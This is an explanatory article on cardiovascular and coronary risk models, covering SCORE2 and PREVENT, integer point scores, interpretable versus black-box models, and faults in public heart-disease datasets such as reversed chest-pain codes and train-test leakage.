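European cardiologists built SCORE from European data in 2003, but it counted only deaths. As treatment improved and more people survived their heart attacks, SCORE missed a growing share of the disease that doctors wanted to prevent. SCORE2 counts both fatal and nonfatal events. Its developers estimated the weights from about 680,000 people in 45 studies, then recalibrated the results for four groups of European countries according to their rates of cardiovascular disease, so the same person gets a lower risk in Spain than in Bulgaria. They also allowed for the chance that a person dies of something else first. Earlier methods ignore this and so overestimate risk in older people.

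The American pooled cohort equations also relied on old data. Many participants in the underlying studies had enrolled decades earlier, when more people smoked and fewer took statins. This helps explain why the equations overestimated risk so much more than PREVENT in the comparison described earlier. PREVENT used mostly recent records from more than six million people. It covers patients from age 30, ten years earlier than the older equations, adds a measure of kidney function, and can estimate risk over 30 years as well as ten.

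### Dropping race

The pooled cohort equations had separate formulas for Black and white women and men. For example, a 55-year-old non-smoking man without diabetes might have a total cholesterol of 213 mg/dL, an HDL ("good") cholesterol of 50 mg/dL and an untreated systolic blood pressure of 120 mmHg. His ten-year risk would be 5.3% if his doctor recorded him as white and 6.1% if Black. With less favourable readings, two men who differed only in recorded race could fall on opposite sides of the threshold for a statin. People of other backgrounds had no separate formula, and doctors usually used the one for white patients.

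PREVENT has separate formulas for women and men but does not use race. The American Heart Association left race out, reasoning that it is a social category and that differences in heart disease between racial groups come largely from living conditions, access to care and discrimination. A score that uses race treats these differences as fixed properties of the patient.

The argument for keeping race is that a score without it can be miscalibrated within each group. Suppose that, among people with identical readings, 12% of one group and 8% of another will have a heart attack or stroke, and that the first group makes up a fifth of the population. A score without race that is perfectly calibrated overall gives all of them 0.2 × 12% + 0.8 × 8% = 8.8%. Doctors then underestimate the first group's risk, and some of its members miss a treatment they would have qualified for.

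The best approach is to measure whatever causes the difference in risk between racial groups. Kidney disease is more common among Black Americans and raises the risk of heart disease, so including kidney function captures part of the gap. PREVENT can also use an index of deprivation based on the patient's postal code. If these inputs explained the whole difference, adding race would change nothing. Researchers can check whether they do by comparing predicted and observed events within each group. This check is more necessary when a score leaves out race, because nobody can see the error by reading the formula.

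PREVENT gives lower risk estimates than the older equations, which overestimated risk. Doctors chose the old treatment thresholds when those equations were in use, so a clinic that adopts PREVENT but keeps the old threshold will prescribe statins to fewer people and miss some who would benefit from them.

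## Choosing the form of the model

The Detrano algorithm, the RF-CL model and PREVENT are all regressions, but other risk models range from simple point scores that a doctor can add up mentally to neural networks with millions of weights. More complex models can fit more complicated patterns, but they are harder to check.

### Point scores

A point score gives each finding a whole number of points and comes with a table that turns the total into a probability. Most point scores begin as a regression. Palazón-Bru, Carbayo-Herencia and colleagues (2016), in *A method to construct a points system to predict cardiovascular disease*, describe how the Framingham researchers make the conversion. Applied to the three-variable Cleveland formula, the method has five steps:

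1. Sort age into bands and let the middle of each band stand for everyone in it. The band 35–39 becomes 37.
2. Pick a reference patient who gets 0 points, here a woman of 35–39 with no pain. Her log odds are −2.29 + 0.07 × 37 − 0.85 − 1.10 × 4 = −4.95.
3. Decide what one point is worth. The Framingham researchers generally use the risk that five years of age add, here 5 × 0.07 = 0.35.
4. Divide each finding's effect by 0.35 and round to the nearest whole number.
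5. Calculate the probability for every possible total.

| Finding | Effect on log odds | Divided by 0.35 | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each five years above 35–39 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Man | 1.70 | 4.86 | 5 |
| Non-anginal pain | 1.10 | 3.14 | 3 |
| Atypical angina | 2.20 | 6.29 | 6 |
| Typical angina | 3.30 | 9.43 | 9 |

The log odds for any total are −4.95 + 0.35 × points, so 10 points mean a 19% probability of CAD, 14 points 49% and 18 points 79%. Here are two patients worked out both ways:

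| Patient | Cleveland formula | Points | Probability from points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 53, atypical angina | 52% | 3 + 5 + 6 = 14 | 49% |
| Woman of 64, typical angina | 56% | 5 + 0 + 9 = 14 | 49% |

Rounding lowers the man's estimate by 3 percentage points and the woman's by 7, the largest error this table can produce. Her estimate falls because the table treats her as 62 and gives typical angina 9 points instead of the exact 9.43.

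A finer scale would nearly remove the problem. If one point stood for one year of age, being male would add 24 points, the three kinds of pain would add 16, 31 and 47, and no estimate would be off by much more than one percentage point. But the doctor would have to add 53, 24 and 31 for the man, and most doctors would use a calculator.

Rounding matters most near a treatment threshold. *Lessons Learned From Cardiovascular Risk Models* (Sullivan, 2004) presents the score sheets that Framingham researchers made for the American cholesterol guideline. For example, a 52-year-old male smoker has a total cholesterol of 220, an HDL cholesterol of 45 and an untreated systolic blood pressure of 146. He gets 6 points for age, 3 for cholesterol, 3 for smoking and 1 each for HDL and blood pressure. His 14 points correspond to a 16% risk of a heart attack or coronary death within ten years, while the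 full equation gives 17%.

Across Sullivan's comparison, the sheets and the equation agreed well, with a kappa of 0.87 (1 is perfect agreement). But of the 262 people the equation put above 20% risk, the level at which the guideline called for aggressive treatment, the sheets put 69 between 10% and 20%. About a quarter of the people at highest risk would have received less treatment because of rounding.

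Rounding weights to whole points can make a score less accurate for a single finding. In *Patient-oriented risk score for predicting death 1 year after myocardial infarction*, one point equals the weight of five years of age, 0.39. Diabetes has a weight of 0.515, or 1.3 points, which rounds to 1, so the score drops about a quarter of the effect of diabetes.

Researchers have also made point scores for CAD itself. *Simple treadmill score to diagnose coronary disease* (2001) fitted a logistic regression to 1,282 men who had a treadmill test and then an angiogram. The score multiplies a code for maximum heart rate by 6, a code for ST depression on the ECG by 5 and a code for age by 4, then adds codes for angina, high cholesterol, diabetes and pain on the treadmill. Its AUC was 0.79, against 0.67 for ST depression alone. Among 476 men at another institution, 22% of those with a low score had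 CAD, 58% of those with an intermediate score and 92% of those with a high score. These rates were similar to the original 27%, 62% and 92%, but the rate in the low group was still far above the 5% at which European doctors now usually stop testing.

### Searching for whole numbers directly

Rounding each weight separately lets the errors add up in one direction, as they did for the 64-year-old woman. *AutoScore* automates this older approach and has the same problem. It ranks the variables with a machine learning model, cuts them into categories and fits a logistic regression. It then makes the lowest-risk category of each variable the reference, so that no points are negative, refits the regression, divides every weight by the smallest one and rounds the results.

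The program does not check how much rounding worsens the fit. For example, dividing weights of 0.40, 0.62 and 0.98 by 0.40 gives 1, 1.55 and 2.45, which round to 1, 2 and 2. The last two findings get the same points, although the third weight is more than 50% larger than the second. The scale also depends on the smallest weight, which may be the least certain.

*Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (2016) introduced RiskSLIM, which makes the whole numbers part of the fitting. It looks for the weights that minimise

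average loss + C₀ × number of variables used

where every weight must come from a fixed list of whole numbers, such as −5 to 5. The loss for one patient is ln(1 + e^(−z)) if the patient has the disease and ln(1 + e^z) if not, so a confident wrong prediction costs a lot. C₀ sets how much a variable must improve the fit to earn a place in the score.

Thirteen variables with 11 allowed values each give about 35 trillion possible scores, too many to try one by one. RiskSLIM uses the shape of the loss, which curves upward like a bowl. It approximates the loss with a few flat planes that touch it from below, and standard software finds the best whole-number score for those planes. RiskSLIM then adds a new plane at that score and repeats until the planes match the true loss at the best score found. It uses the patients' records only to calculate each new plane, so adding patients does not enlarge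 the whole-number search, but adding variables does.

In RiskSLIM, each point adds one unit of log odds, which multiplies the odds by 2.7. On that scale, the weight for a year of age, 0.07, would round to zero, so the modeller has to divide age into bands beforehand.

*FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) deals with both the scale and the slow search. The algorithm first ignores the whole-number rule and adds variables one at a time, keeping several of the best partial models at each stage. This produces a pool of accurate models that use few variables. For each model, it then tries many multipliers to scale the weights before rounding, and rounds the weights one after another to keep the loss low. In the Cleveland formula, a multiplier of 1 would turn the weights for pain and sex (1.10 and 1.70) into 1 and 2, while a multiplier of 1/0.35 would give 3 and 5. The method doesn't guarantee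 the best possible score, but it returns the whole pool, so a hospital without a thallium camera can pick a score that doesn't need the scan.

*SHAPoint* (Meirman, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) builds a points score that approximates the behaviour of a complex model rather than fitting patients' outcomes directly. It first trains a large set of decision trees and uses SHAP values to find the most influential variables. It can also add columns of random numbers to the data and stop choosing variables as soon as a random column is selected. For each chosen variable, a small tree then groups patients with similar SHAP values, and each group gets a whole number of points. The user limits the number of variables and groups.

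On 70,000 public records of cardiovascular disease, a score using only blood pressure, age and cholesterol had an AUC of about 0.784, compared with 0.799 for the full model with 11 variables. Across 1,000 pairs of one sick and one healthy person, the three-variable score would rank about 15 more pairs in the wrong order than the full model. That is a small loss for a score that fits on a card, though researchers would still have to work out the probability of disease for each total.

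### Regression, trees and curves

A logistic regression with its original weights avoids rounding but needs a calculator. It also assumes that each variable has a straight-line effect on the log odds, so an increase in age from 40 to 50 raises the odds by the same factor as an increase from 70 to 80.

A decision tree makes no such assumption. It is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the thallium scan is abnormal and then whether any vessel contains calcium, and each path ends in a prediction. A tree with five or six questions is easy to follow. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) reports on a tree fitted to the Cleveland records and tested on 60 patients. The paper's precision and recall figures imply that the tree correctly classified 27 of the 32 patients without CAD and 21 of the 28 with it, or 80% overall. With so few patients, the margin of error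 is about ten points, too wide to show whether the tree is worse than a regression.

Trees also change easily when the data change. Most programs choose the top question first and build downwards. In Pattabhi's corrected figures for Cleveland, asking only whether the patient has typical angina classifies 230 of 303 patients correctly, and asking only whether the thallium scan is abnormal classifies 230 of 301 correctly. Replacing a few patients could therefore change the first question and every question below it, though the new tree might be just as accurate.

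A generalised additive model keeps the sum from logistic regression but replaces each straight line with a curve:

z = b₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Each f is a curve fitted to the data for one variable. Its height at the patient's value is the amount that variable adds to the log odds. If all the curves are straight lines, the model is an ordinary logistic regression.

In the Cleveland records, the log odds of CAD are +0.99 for typical angina, −1.32 for atypical angina, −1.52 for non-anginal pain and −0.83 for no pain. A straight line cannot drop, level off and rise again across these categories, but an additive model can. It would reproduce the rise for patients with no pain even though that rise probably comes from referral. A cardiologist who looks at the curve can spot the rise and flatten it.

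The explainable boosting machine is a widely used recent version of the generalized additive model. It builds a curve for each variable from many tiny decision trees, each of which uses only that variable and slightly corrects the prediction so far. The program cycles through the variables over thousands of rounds, so the effect of two variables that carry the same information tends to be split between them. It can then add terms for pairs of variables, which are shown as coloured grids. The model is too large to calculate by head, but anyone can look at its curves, and a patient's result is exactly the sum of the values read from the curves and any grids.

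### Models nobody can read

Boosted trees, such as XGBoost and CatBoost, also build a prediction from many small corrections, but each tree can combine any of the variables. Meirman and colleagues' settings allow 100 to 1,000 trees, each 3 to 10 levels deep, so a model can have from 800 to about a million leaves. A person can read a single tree but cannot follow how all the trees add up to a prediction.

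A neural network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums, applying a simple nonlinear function after each layer. Without the middle layers, it would be a logistic regression. Tabular foundation models, such as TabPFN and TabICL, are large neural networks pretrained on a great many data tables, most of them artificial. The user supplies the records of past patients and of the new patient, and the network returns a probability without further training. It has no weights specific to heart disease that anyone could inspect.

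### Rudin's argument and its premise

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that developers should build interpretable models for such decisions from the start, because explaining black boxes perpetuates a bad practice. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), which Rudin co-wrote, argues that black boxes should be used only if they are shown to be absolutely necessary, and doubts that they ever are. It also notes that machine learning developed through tasks such as online advertising, where a wrong prediction does little harm, and that most people who use it never try to build an interpretable model.

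The paper also treats secret models as black boxes, so even a five-line point score counts as a black box if the company that owns it won't publish the points.

The argument depends heavily on readable models being about as accurate as black-box models. If a readable model missed many more cases of CAD, a patient could reasonably prefer the black box, just as people take drugs that work for reasons nobody fully understands. The evidence on coronary disease so far favours Rudin. Winther's group found that a logistic regression did about as well as their machine learning program, and Wolfrath's regression lost less accuracy than the transformer on patients from other hospitals.

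Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test, described in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*. They used answers from 442,067 people in a 2022 American health survey and trained ten kinds of model to identify those who had ever had a heart attack, about 6% of the group. Earlier studies of this survey typically report AUCs near 0.89.

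Two of the 39 variables were suspect: whether the person had ever been diagnosed with angina or coronary heart disease, and whether they had ever had a chest CT scan. Doctors often make that diagnosis or order that scan because of a heart attack. Such variables reveal the outcome to the model, which then does little to find people with undiagnosed disease. The researchers ran every model with and without these two variables.

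| Model | AUC with all 39 variables | AUC without the two leaking variables |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8911 | 0.8405 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.8927 | 0.8430 |
| Neural network | 0.8927 | 0.8432 |
| CatBoost | 0.8933 | 0.8439 |
| TabICL | 0.8933 | 0.8440 |

Removing the two variables lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05, roughly eleven times the gap between the best and worst of the ten models. The explainable boosting machine came within 0.001 of the best model, and its differences from the other nine were all below 0.005, which the researchers had decided in advance would not matter. It scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL took 19 minutes. When the researchers applied the 2022 models unchanged to 430,755 people from the 2023 survey, every AUC fell by less than 0.002.

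This is strong evidence for Rudin's premise on data like this, but the data may not have contained much detail for complex models to use. Survey answers are coarse, and the outcome was a heart attack that people remembered rather than a narrowing on an angiogram. Calling the model "readable" is also generous, since it has 37 variables and extra terms for pairs, and a doctor would need some time to go through all the curves.

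The models differed far more in calibration. The researchers had trained the conventional models to give extra weight to the rare heart attacks, and these models' probabilities were off by 23 to 29 percentage points on average. The two foundation models, which used no such weighting, were off by about one point. When the researchers refitted the explainable boosting machine without the extra weight, its error fell to 0.3 points. The weighting caused the problem, and it could have done so in any form of model.

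Readability did help the researchers investigate an unfair result. With a single threshold, the explainable boosting machine found 89.0% of the men's heart attacks and 75.4% of the women's. XGBoost had nearly the same gap. Deleting every term that contained sex still left a gap of about four percentage points, because other variables carry some of the same information. Editing those terms and adjusting the constant for each sex reduced the gap to one point but slightly increased false alarms. Setting separate thresholds for men and women worked about as well and can be done with any model. The readable model's advantage was that it helped identify where the gap came from, since its terms showed sex interacting with age, smoking and general health.

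### Why many models fit equally well

Ten very different models had nearly the same AUC in the survey, which is common. Statisticians call a group of models that fit about equally well a Rashomon set, after the Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime.

Overlapping variables are one reason that models with different weights can be almost equally accurate. Suppose two findings usually occur together, and one model gives them weights of 1.0 and 0.2 while another gives them 0.6 each. Both models add 1.2 to the score of a patient with both findings and 0 to the score of a patient with neither. Their scores differ only for the few patients with only one finding, so their overall accuracy is almost identical.

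For those few patients, the choice of model matters. Someone who starts at 17% and has only the first finding goes to 36% under one model and 27% under the other. Averages over thousands of people do not show such differences. In the survey, the tree-based models' predictions correlated at about 0.99 with those of the explainable boosting machine. The foundation models' predictions correlated at only 0.83, although TabICL's AUC was nearly the same. That difference may partly come from the extra weight in training, which stretched the other models' probabilities.

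When a dataset is small, more models appear to perform equally well. An AUC of 0.90 measured on the 303 Cleveland patients has a margin of error of about 0.04 either way, which would make many models of different quality hard to tell apart.

A large Rashomon set supports Rudin's case. If hundreds of models are equally accurate, at least one is likely to be simple, so it makes sense to look for it. FasterRisk applies this idea by producing a pool of scores. But a large set also weakens the common claim that readable models reveal which findings matter. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, fitted a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and a logistic regression to data from 1,189 heart patients. Both models ranked the slope of the exercise ECG and the type of chest pain among the most important variables, but they ordered the rest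 differently. A doctor who reads only one of these models learns how that model weighs the findings, but an equally good model may weigh them differently.

### Electrocardiograms and CT scans

All this evidence comes from tables of features that people chose to measure. A ten-second ECG from 12 leads, recorded 500 times a second, is instead a list of 60,000 numbers that mean nothing individually. A score can use only the features that cardiologists have learned to name, such as ST depression during exercise, whereas a neural network can use the whole trace. Networks have learned to estimate a person's sex and to detect a weak heart muscle from ECGs that look normal to cardiologists. Rudin's premise is much harder to defend here, because no interpretable model of the raw trace does as well.

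The gain for CAD looks modest so far. In the small ECG-SMART study, the program used only the resting ECG and ranked patients about as well as the RF-CL model, but combining the two barely helped.

Combining the RF-CL model with the ECG network adds little, plausibly because the network can work out a person's age and sex from the ECG, and the RF-CL model already uses both. A doctor who multiplied the RF-CL odds by a likelihood ratio for the network's result could therefore count that information twice. Researchers can avoid this by fitting one regression with both results as inputs.

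In CT, the best-supported gain comes from the calcium score, a number that anyone can understand. Adding it raised the RF-CL model's AUC by 0.10, more than 20 times the difference between the best and worst models in the survey. A scan also shows things the score doesn't measure, such as soft deposits and the exact shape of a narrowing. Neural networks can outline deposits and measure their volume. Nobody can follow how a network draws an outline, but a radiologist can check it against the scan. A cardiologist has no comparable way to check a program that reads an ECG and returns only a probability.

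Networks that read images can also rely on features unrelated to the disease. Padmanabhan and colleagues cite one that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays partly from marks specific to each hospital. In Leinonen's ECG study, random splits overstated the residual neural network's AUC by about twice as much as the logistic regression's, so testing at a new hospital matters more for the network.

A hospital can limit the risk of using a neural network by restricting it to one task, such as measuring coronary calcium or reading the ECG, and entering its result into a short formula as a single variable. The doctor can then see how much the network changed the estimate. If the network fails on a new ECG machine, the doctor can switch to a second formula fitted without that variable. The Detrano algorithm likewise used a separate formula for patients who had no thallium scan.

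## Checking the data before trusting an explanation

A doctor can follow every step of a readable model and still draw the wrong conclusion if its variables are mislabelled. In November 2026 Pattabhi showed that the documentation for the public copy of Detrano's data lists the four types of chest pain in reverse order. Patients with typical angina therefore appear as "asymptomatic", and patients with no pain appear to have typical angina. As a result, researchers explaining models fitted to these data have reported that having no chest pain raises the risk of CAD, and some have offered medical reasons for it.

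### How the data became public

In July 1988 David Aha of the University of California, Irvine (UCI), prepared the patient records from Cleveland, Budapest, Long Beach and Switzerland for the university's public collection of machine learning datasets. *Heart Disease Databases* (Aha, 1988) lists 76 variables for each patient, including the drugs in use during the exercise test and the state of ten sections of the coronary arteries on the angiogram. Aha also made a shorter copy with the 14 variables that earlier experiments had used, 13 predictors and the diagnosis. Nearly all later work has used the shorter copy, which leaves out smoking and family history, two of the five risk factors in the RF-CL model.

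The documentation contains some guesses, such as the note "I believe this is 1 = yes" next to the smoking variable. The unit in one exercise protocol is also marked as uncertain. Somebody working from unclear notes could easily have reversed the pain codes, but nobody has established how the reversal happened.

The UCI files also hold fewer patients than the 1989 study.

| Hospitals | Patients, 1989 study | Patients, UCI files | With CAD, 1989 study | With CAD, UCI files |
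|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland | 303 | 303 | 46% | 46% |
| Budapest | 425 | 294 | 38% | 36% |
| Long Beach | 200 | 200 | 75% | 75% |
| Zurich and Basel | 143 | 123 | 81% | 93% |

Aha gives no reason for the 151 missing patients. Losing the 131 from Budapest barely changes the share with CAD, but losing the 20 from Switzerland does. If 81% of the original 143 Swiss patients had CAD, about 27 did not, and the UCI file has only eight patients without it. Nearly all the missing Swiss patients therefore did not have CAD. A test on the Swiss file measures a model's specificity on only eight people, and a rule that calls everyone diseased is right 93% of the time.

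### The reversed chest-pain codes

The documentation codes chest pain as 1 for typical angina, 2 for atypical angina, 3 for non-anginal pain and 4 for asymptomatic patients. By this coding, 73% of the asymptomatic Cleveland patients had CAD, compared with 30% of those with typical angina. Diamond and Forrester's table and later scores instead assign a higher probability of CAD to patients with typical angina.

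Pattabhi first compared the Cleveland file with the study that Detrano's group published in 1986. The numbers of patients with one, two and three narrowed vessels and with left main disease match exactly, so these are the same people. The 1986 study also gives the share of patients with each of the four types of pain, separately for men and women with and without CAD, which makes 16 percentages. Pattabhi tried all 24 ways to assign the file's four codes to the types of pain. The documented order matches none of the percentages, the reverse order matches 15, and no other order matches more than nine. The percentage that the reverse order doesn't match is probably a misprint, because no whole number of the 34 patients in that group rounds to 27%.

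The 1986 formula, with its weight of −1.10 for pain, provides a second comparison. When Pattabhi fitted the same formula to the UCI codes, the weight came out as +1.10 and the constant as −7.77 instead of −2.29. This is what a reversed code would produce. If the correct code is 5 minus the stored code, then:

−2.29 − 1.10 × (5 − stored code) = −7.79 + 1.10 × stored code

The small difference from −7.77 comes from rounding.

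The other evidence comes from the longer files for Budapest, Switzerland and Long Beach, which record each of the three features of typical angina separately for each patient. A patient with no pain should have none of them.

| Hospitals | Patients labelled "asymptomatic" who had all three features | Patients labelled "typical angina" who had none |
|---|---|---|
| Budapest | 118 of 123 | 10 of 11 |
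| Switzerland | 91 of 98 | 4 of 4 |
| Long Beach | 126 of 131 | 8 of 8 |

This evidence is about as clear as old records can provide, but it does not cover Cleveland, because the longer Cleveland file is damaged and lacks the three features. For Cleveland, the evidence comes from the 1986 study. Two separate parts of that study support the same conclusion, and anyone with the public file can repeat the comparison. Subtracting the codes from 5 corrects them in any of the four files.

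The mistake is at least 36 years old. Gennari's copy from March 1990 replaces the numbers with words and already uses "asympt" for code 4. Aha's documentation has an earlier date, but it cites papers from 1989, so somebody must have revised it after 1988.

### Why accuracy did not reveal the error

A model can tell the four groups of patients apart whatever they are called. If the codes are reversed, logistic regression flips the sign of one weight and adjusts the constant, and every patient gets the same probability as before. Pattabhi found an AUC of 0.903 either way. For models made of many decision trees, the AUC changed by at most 0.002. Researchers who competed for decades over accuracy on these data therefore had no reason to check the labels.

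Automatic quality checks miss the error too. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, score the Cleveland file at 100% for validity and call it well documented. Their validity check tests whether each value is a documented code, and both 1 and 4 are. They say accuracy and consistency can't be assessed without the clinic's own records or a second version of the same facts. That is too pessimistic about the labels, which could be checked against the 1986 paper for Cleveland and against the three symptom variables for the other hospitals.

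Many explanations also leave out the direction of an effect. Raman, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Coronary Heart Disease Prediction*, calculated SHAP values, each input's share of a prediction, for a model fitted to the Cleveland data. They ranked the variables by the average size of their SHAP values, ignoring the sign. Chest pain ranked near the top, and they described the leading variables as broadly consistent with the medical literature. That description is correct, but the ranking would be the same if the labels were reversed.

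### A patient at 12% instead of 79%

The error reaches patients when somebody has to turn a description of their pain into a code. Suppose a developer fits the three-variable formula to the UCI file and builds a web form around it, with a menu of the four documented pain types. The formula is:

z = −7.77 + 0.07 × age − 0.85 × sex + 1.10 × code

Sex is −1 for men and +1 for women, as in the 1986 study. A man of 55 has typical angina. Patients like him have code 4 in the file, so the correct calculation is:

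z = −7.77 + 3.85 + 0.85 + 4.40 = 1.33, so p = 79%

His doctor chooses "typical angina" from the menu, which enters code 1:

z = −7.77 + 3.85 + 0.85 + 1.10 = −1.97, so p = 12%

The wrong code divides his odds of CAD by 27. Even a positive exercise ECG followed by a positive CT scan would raise his estimated probability from 12% to only about 41%, using the earlier likelihood ratios. Under the European thresholds, a doctor could begin with a calcium scan at 12%, and a score of zero could end the testing. A man of the same age with no pain would get an estimate of 79%.

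The developer's own tests would not catch this, because the formula fails only when a doctor uses the menu. The tests would take the codes straight from the file, where the weight of +1.10 is correct.

### What the published explanations claim

Pattabhi looked for the error in published work by searching Google Scholar for papers since 2010 that mention SHAP, Cleveland, heart disease, chest pain and the word "asymptomatic". The search returned 269 records, and 230 remained after Pattabhi removed duplicates and papers on other subjects. Pattabhi drew a random sample of 150 from these and was able to read 124.

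Only 32 of the 124 papers state whether a named type of chest pain raises or lowers the risk, and 25 of these (78%, confidence interval 61% to 89%) give the wrong direction. In 22 of the 25, the error follows from the documented labels. The other three have different causes, such as a copy of the data with reversed outcomes. Nine of the 22 also give a clinical reason for the result. Devam Dave and colleagues, for example, wrote in 2020 that "asymptomatic chest pain is actually the most severe out of the four types". Others argued that severe heart disease often causes few symptoms, which is true of some patients and makes the explanation easy to believe.

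The seven papers with the right direction are hardly reassuring. Three contradict their own data or table of codes, two seem to have used a copy in which a second error cancels the first, and one assigns the codes inconsistently. Pattabhi could not tell which copy the seventh used. None of the 124 papers mentions the reversal, not even a 2026 audit by Muzammal Hussain of faults in these files.

The 78% figure probably overstates the problem in the wider literature, because the search required the word "asymptomatic", and papers that use it are more likely to make a claim about that group. The classification is also partly a matter of judgement. The language model Claude classified the papers first and Pattabhi reviewed the results, then reclassified 52 of the papers about a week later. The two rounds matched on 42 of the 50 papers that Pattabhi could read. Most of the mismatches were about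 whether a paper stated a direction. Where both rounds recorded a direction, they matched on whether it was right in 24 of 25 papers. Pattabhi already knew the overall results when reclassifying the papers, so an outside reader should still repeat the exercise.

### Language models read the labels

Wrong names do lower accuracy when the program reads them. Some researchers now write out each patient's data as text and ask a language model whether the patient has CAD. Pattabhi tried this on the 303 Cleveland patients with three small open models from 2024, which had no training on the Cleveland records. Each model received the patient's age, sex and type of chest pain, and Pattabhi ranked the patients by the probability it gave to the answer "Yes". These are the AUCs:

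| Model | Documented pain labels | Pain left out | Corrected pain labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

Using the documented labels lowered the models' AUC by between 0.12 and 0.33. Two of the three models did better with no information about pain than with the wrong label. Llama gave an average probability of disease of 29% to patients whom the text described as having typical angina and 2% to those described as asymptomatic. This ordering makes medical sense, but with the documented labels it ranked the sickest group lowest.

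With all 13 variables in the text, the loss was much smaller, from 0.002 to 0.08, because the other findings made up for the wrong label. The test is also limited because Qwen and Phi almost never favoured "Yes" when they had only three facts, so their AUCs come from ranking very small probabilities that no doctor could use. Pattabhi planned to repeat the test on the Budapest patients but did not. A larger model might detect that the label does not fit the other findings, but nobody has tried that on these data.

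### Faults in the public copies

The reversed labels have spread beyond UCI to OpenML and PMLB, two other public collections of datasets, and to two copies on Kaggle with about 400,000 downloads between them. When Pattabhi checked the UCI page for Janosi and colleagues' dataset on 17 and 18 November 2026, it still had the reversed labels and had received 1.26 million views. Pattabhi's revised paper of 25 November still asks UCI to correct them.

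The most downloaded Kaggle copy that Pattabhi checked, with 386,000 downloads, has different faults. Its outcome column is reversed, so 1 means healthy and 0 means diseased. It also swaps only the first and last pain codes and gives no labels. A user who reads its code 0 as "asymptomatic" is wrong about both the pain and the outcome, but still correctly concludes that pain-free patients have a lower risk.

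Mohiuddin, Hossain and Sayeed (2026), in *A comparative performance analysis of ensemble learning and regularized neural networks*, almost certainly used a copy of the Cleveland data with the outcomes reversed. They report 165 patients with heart disease and 138 without, whereas Cleveland had 139 with and 164 without. In their data, exercise-induced angina, ST depression and calcium in the vessels are all associated with less disease. They carefully compared 12 models on 25 held-out groups of patients, and their best AUC was 0.909. Reversing the outcomes leaves the AUC unchanged, because ranking patients by their chance of being healthy also ranks them, in reverse order, by their chance of being ill.

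Reversing the outcome labels swaps sensitivity and specificity. Mohiuddin and colleagues report a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 79% for their best model. If "positive" means healthy, the model misses 21 of every 100 patients with CAD, rather than the 11 the paper implies.

The Kaggle file also repeats patients, with 302 different people spread over 1,025 rows, an average of about 3.4 rows each. If a researcher tests on a random fifth of the rows, copies of most test patients will remain in the training data. For a test patient who appears three times, the chance that the other two rows are also in the test set is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. For one who appears four times, it is under 1%. A model can then get nearly every test patient right by memorizing the training data, so its accuracy is almost no guide to how well it will do on new patients.

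Some datasets with different names contain the same patients. The UCI Machine Learning Repository lists *Statlog (Heart)*, a dataset of 270 patients, separately from its heart disease files and describes it as similar to them. Pattabhi matched all 270 to Cleveland patients. Training a model on the Cleveland file and testing it on Statlog therefore looks like external validation, but the test patients are also in the training data. Some Kaggle files have 1,190 rows, exactly the sum of the four UCI files and Statlog, so they very probably contain 270 Cleveland patients twice.

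### The 99% accuracy that came from leakage

Leakage occurs when information from the test patients reaches the model during training. In 2024 Iacobescu and colleagues reported that a simple program could identify people with heart disease in an American health survey with 99% accuracy. Eltawil, Byham-Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on Iacobescu et al. Evaluating Binary Classifiers for Cardiovascular Disease Prediction*, traced the result to the order of two steps.

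The program, called k-nearest neighbours, finds the people in the training data who are most similar to a new person and predicts from their outcomes. Here it used only the two nearest. About 8% of the 306,939 people in the survey had heart disease, and Iacobescu's group evened out the numbers before training. Their method creates artificial patients by blending pairs of similar real ones:

new patient = first patient + λ × (second patient − first patient), with λ a random number between 0 and 1

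The resampling method adds artificial records, then deletes records whose outcome differs from that of their neighbours. The researchers set aside 30% of the data for testing only after this process had increased it to 472,485 records. A real patient could therefore be in the test set while an artificial near-copy was in the training set. The deletions also removed many of the hardest cases before testing.

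Eltawil and colleagues repeated the work in the published order and then again with the split first.

| Model | Split last, as published | Split first |
|---|---|---|
| k-nearest neighbours | 92% | 77% |
| Logistic regression | 85% | 68% |
| Random forest | 95% | 84% |
| Gradient boosting | 95% | 87% |

Their reconstruction reached 92%, so seven percentage points of the original 99% remain unexplained. Accuracy is also the wrong measure for this task. Because 8% of people have the disease, a rule that calls everyone healthy is right 92% of the time, which is higher than the corrected accuracy of all four models in the last column.

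Researchers can use the same balancing method safely if they split the data before balancing it. Raman and colleagues did so for the Cleveland patients and for a second dataset from the Framingham study. They report that their preliminary Framingham results, from before they corrected the order of these steps, were probably too good.

### A real pattern with a misleading meaning

Correct data can also lead to a dangerous explanation. In the 1990s, researchers built models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) explains that doctors knew pneumonia was dangerous for people with asthma and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where they did so well that they died at a lower rate than other patients.

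Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die under ordinary care, 8% die in intensive care, and 11% of patients without asthma die. The hospital's records would show a death rate of 8% for patients with asthma and 11% for the others, and more records from the same hospital would show the same difference. The model correctly predicts what happens to patients with asthma under existing care. But if the hospital used it to choose whom to send home, the risk of death for patients with asthma who were sent home would rise from 8% to 20% or more.

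The most accurate model in the project was a neural network, but the researchers judged it too risky to use on patients. They could see and remove the asthma effect in a readable model, but the network might contain similar effects that nobody had thought of. This is a strong practical argument for Rudin's position. Deleting the asthma variable from a network may not work, because other variables, such as the patient's drugs, can often indicate asthma.

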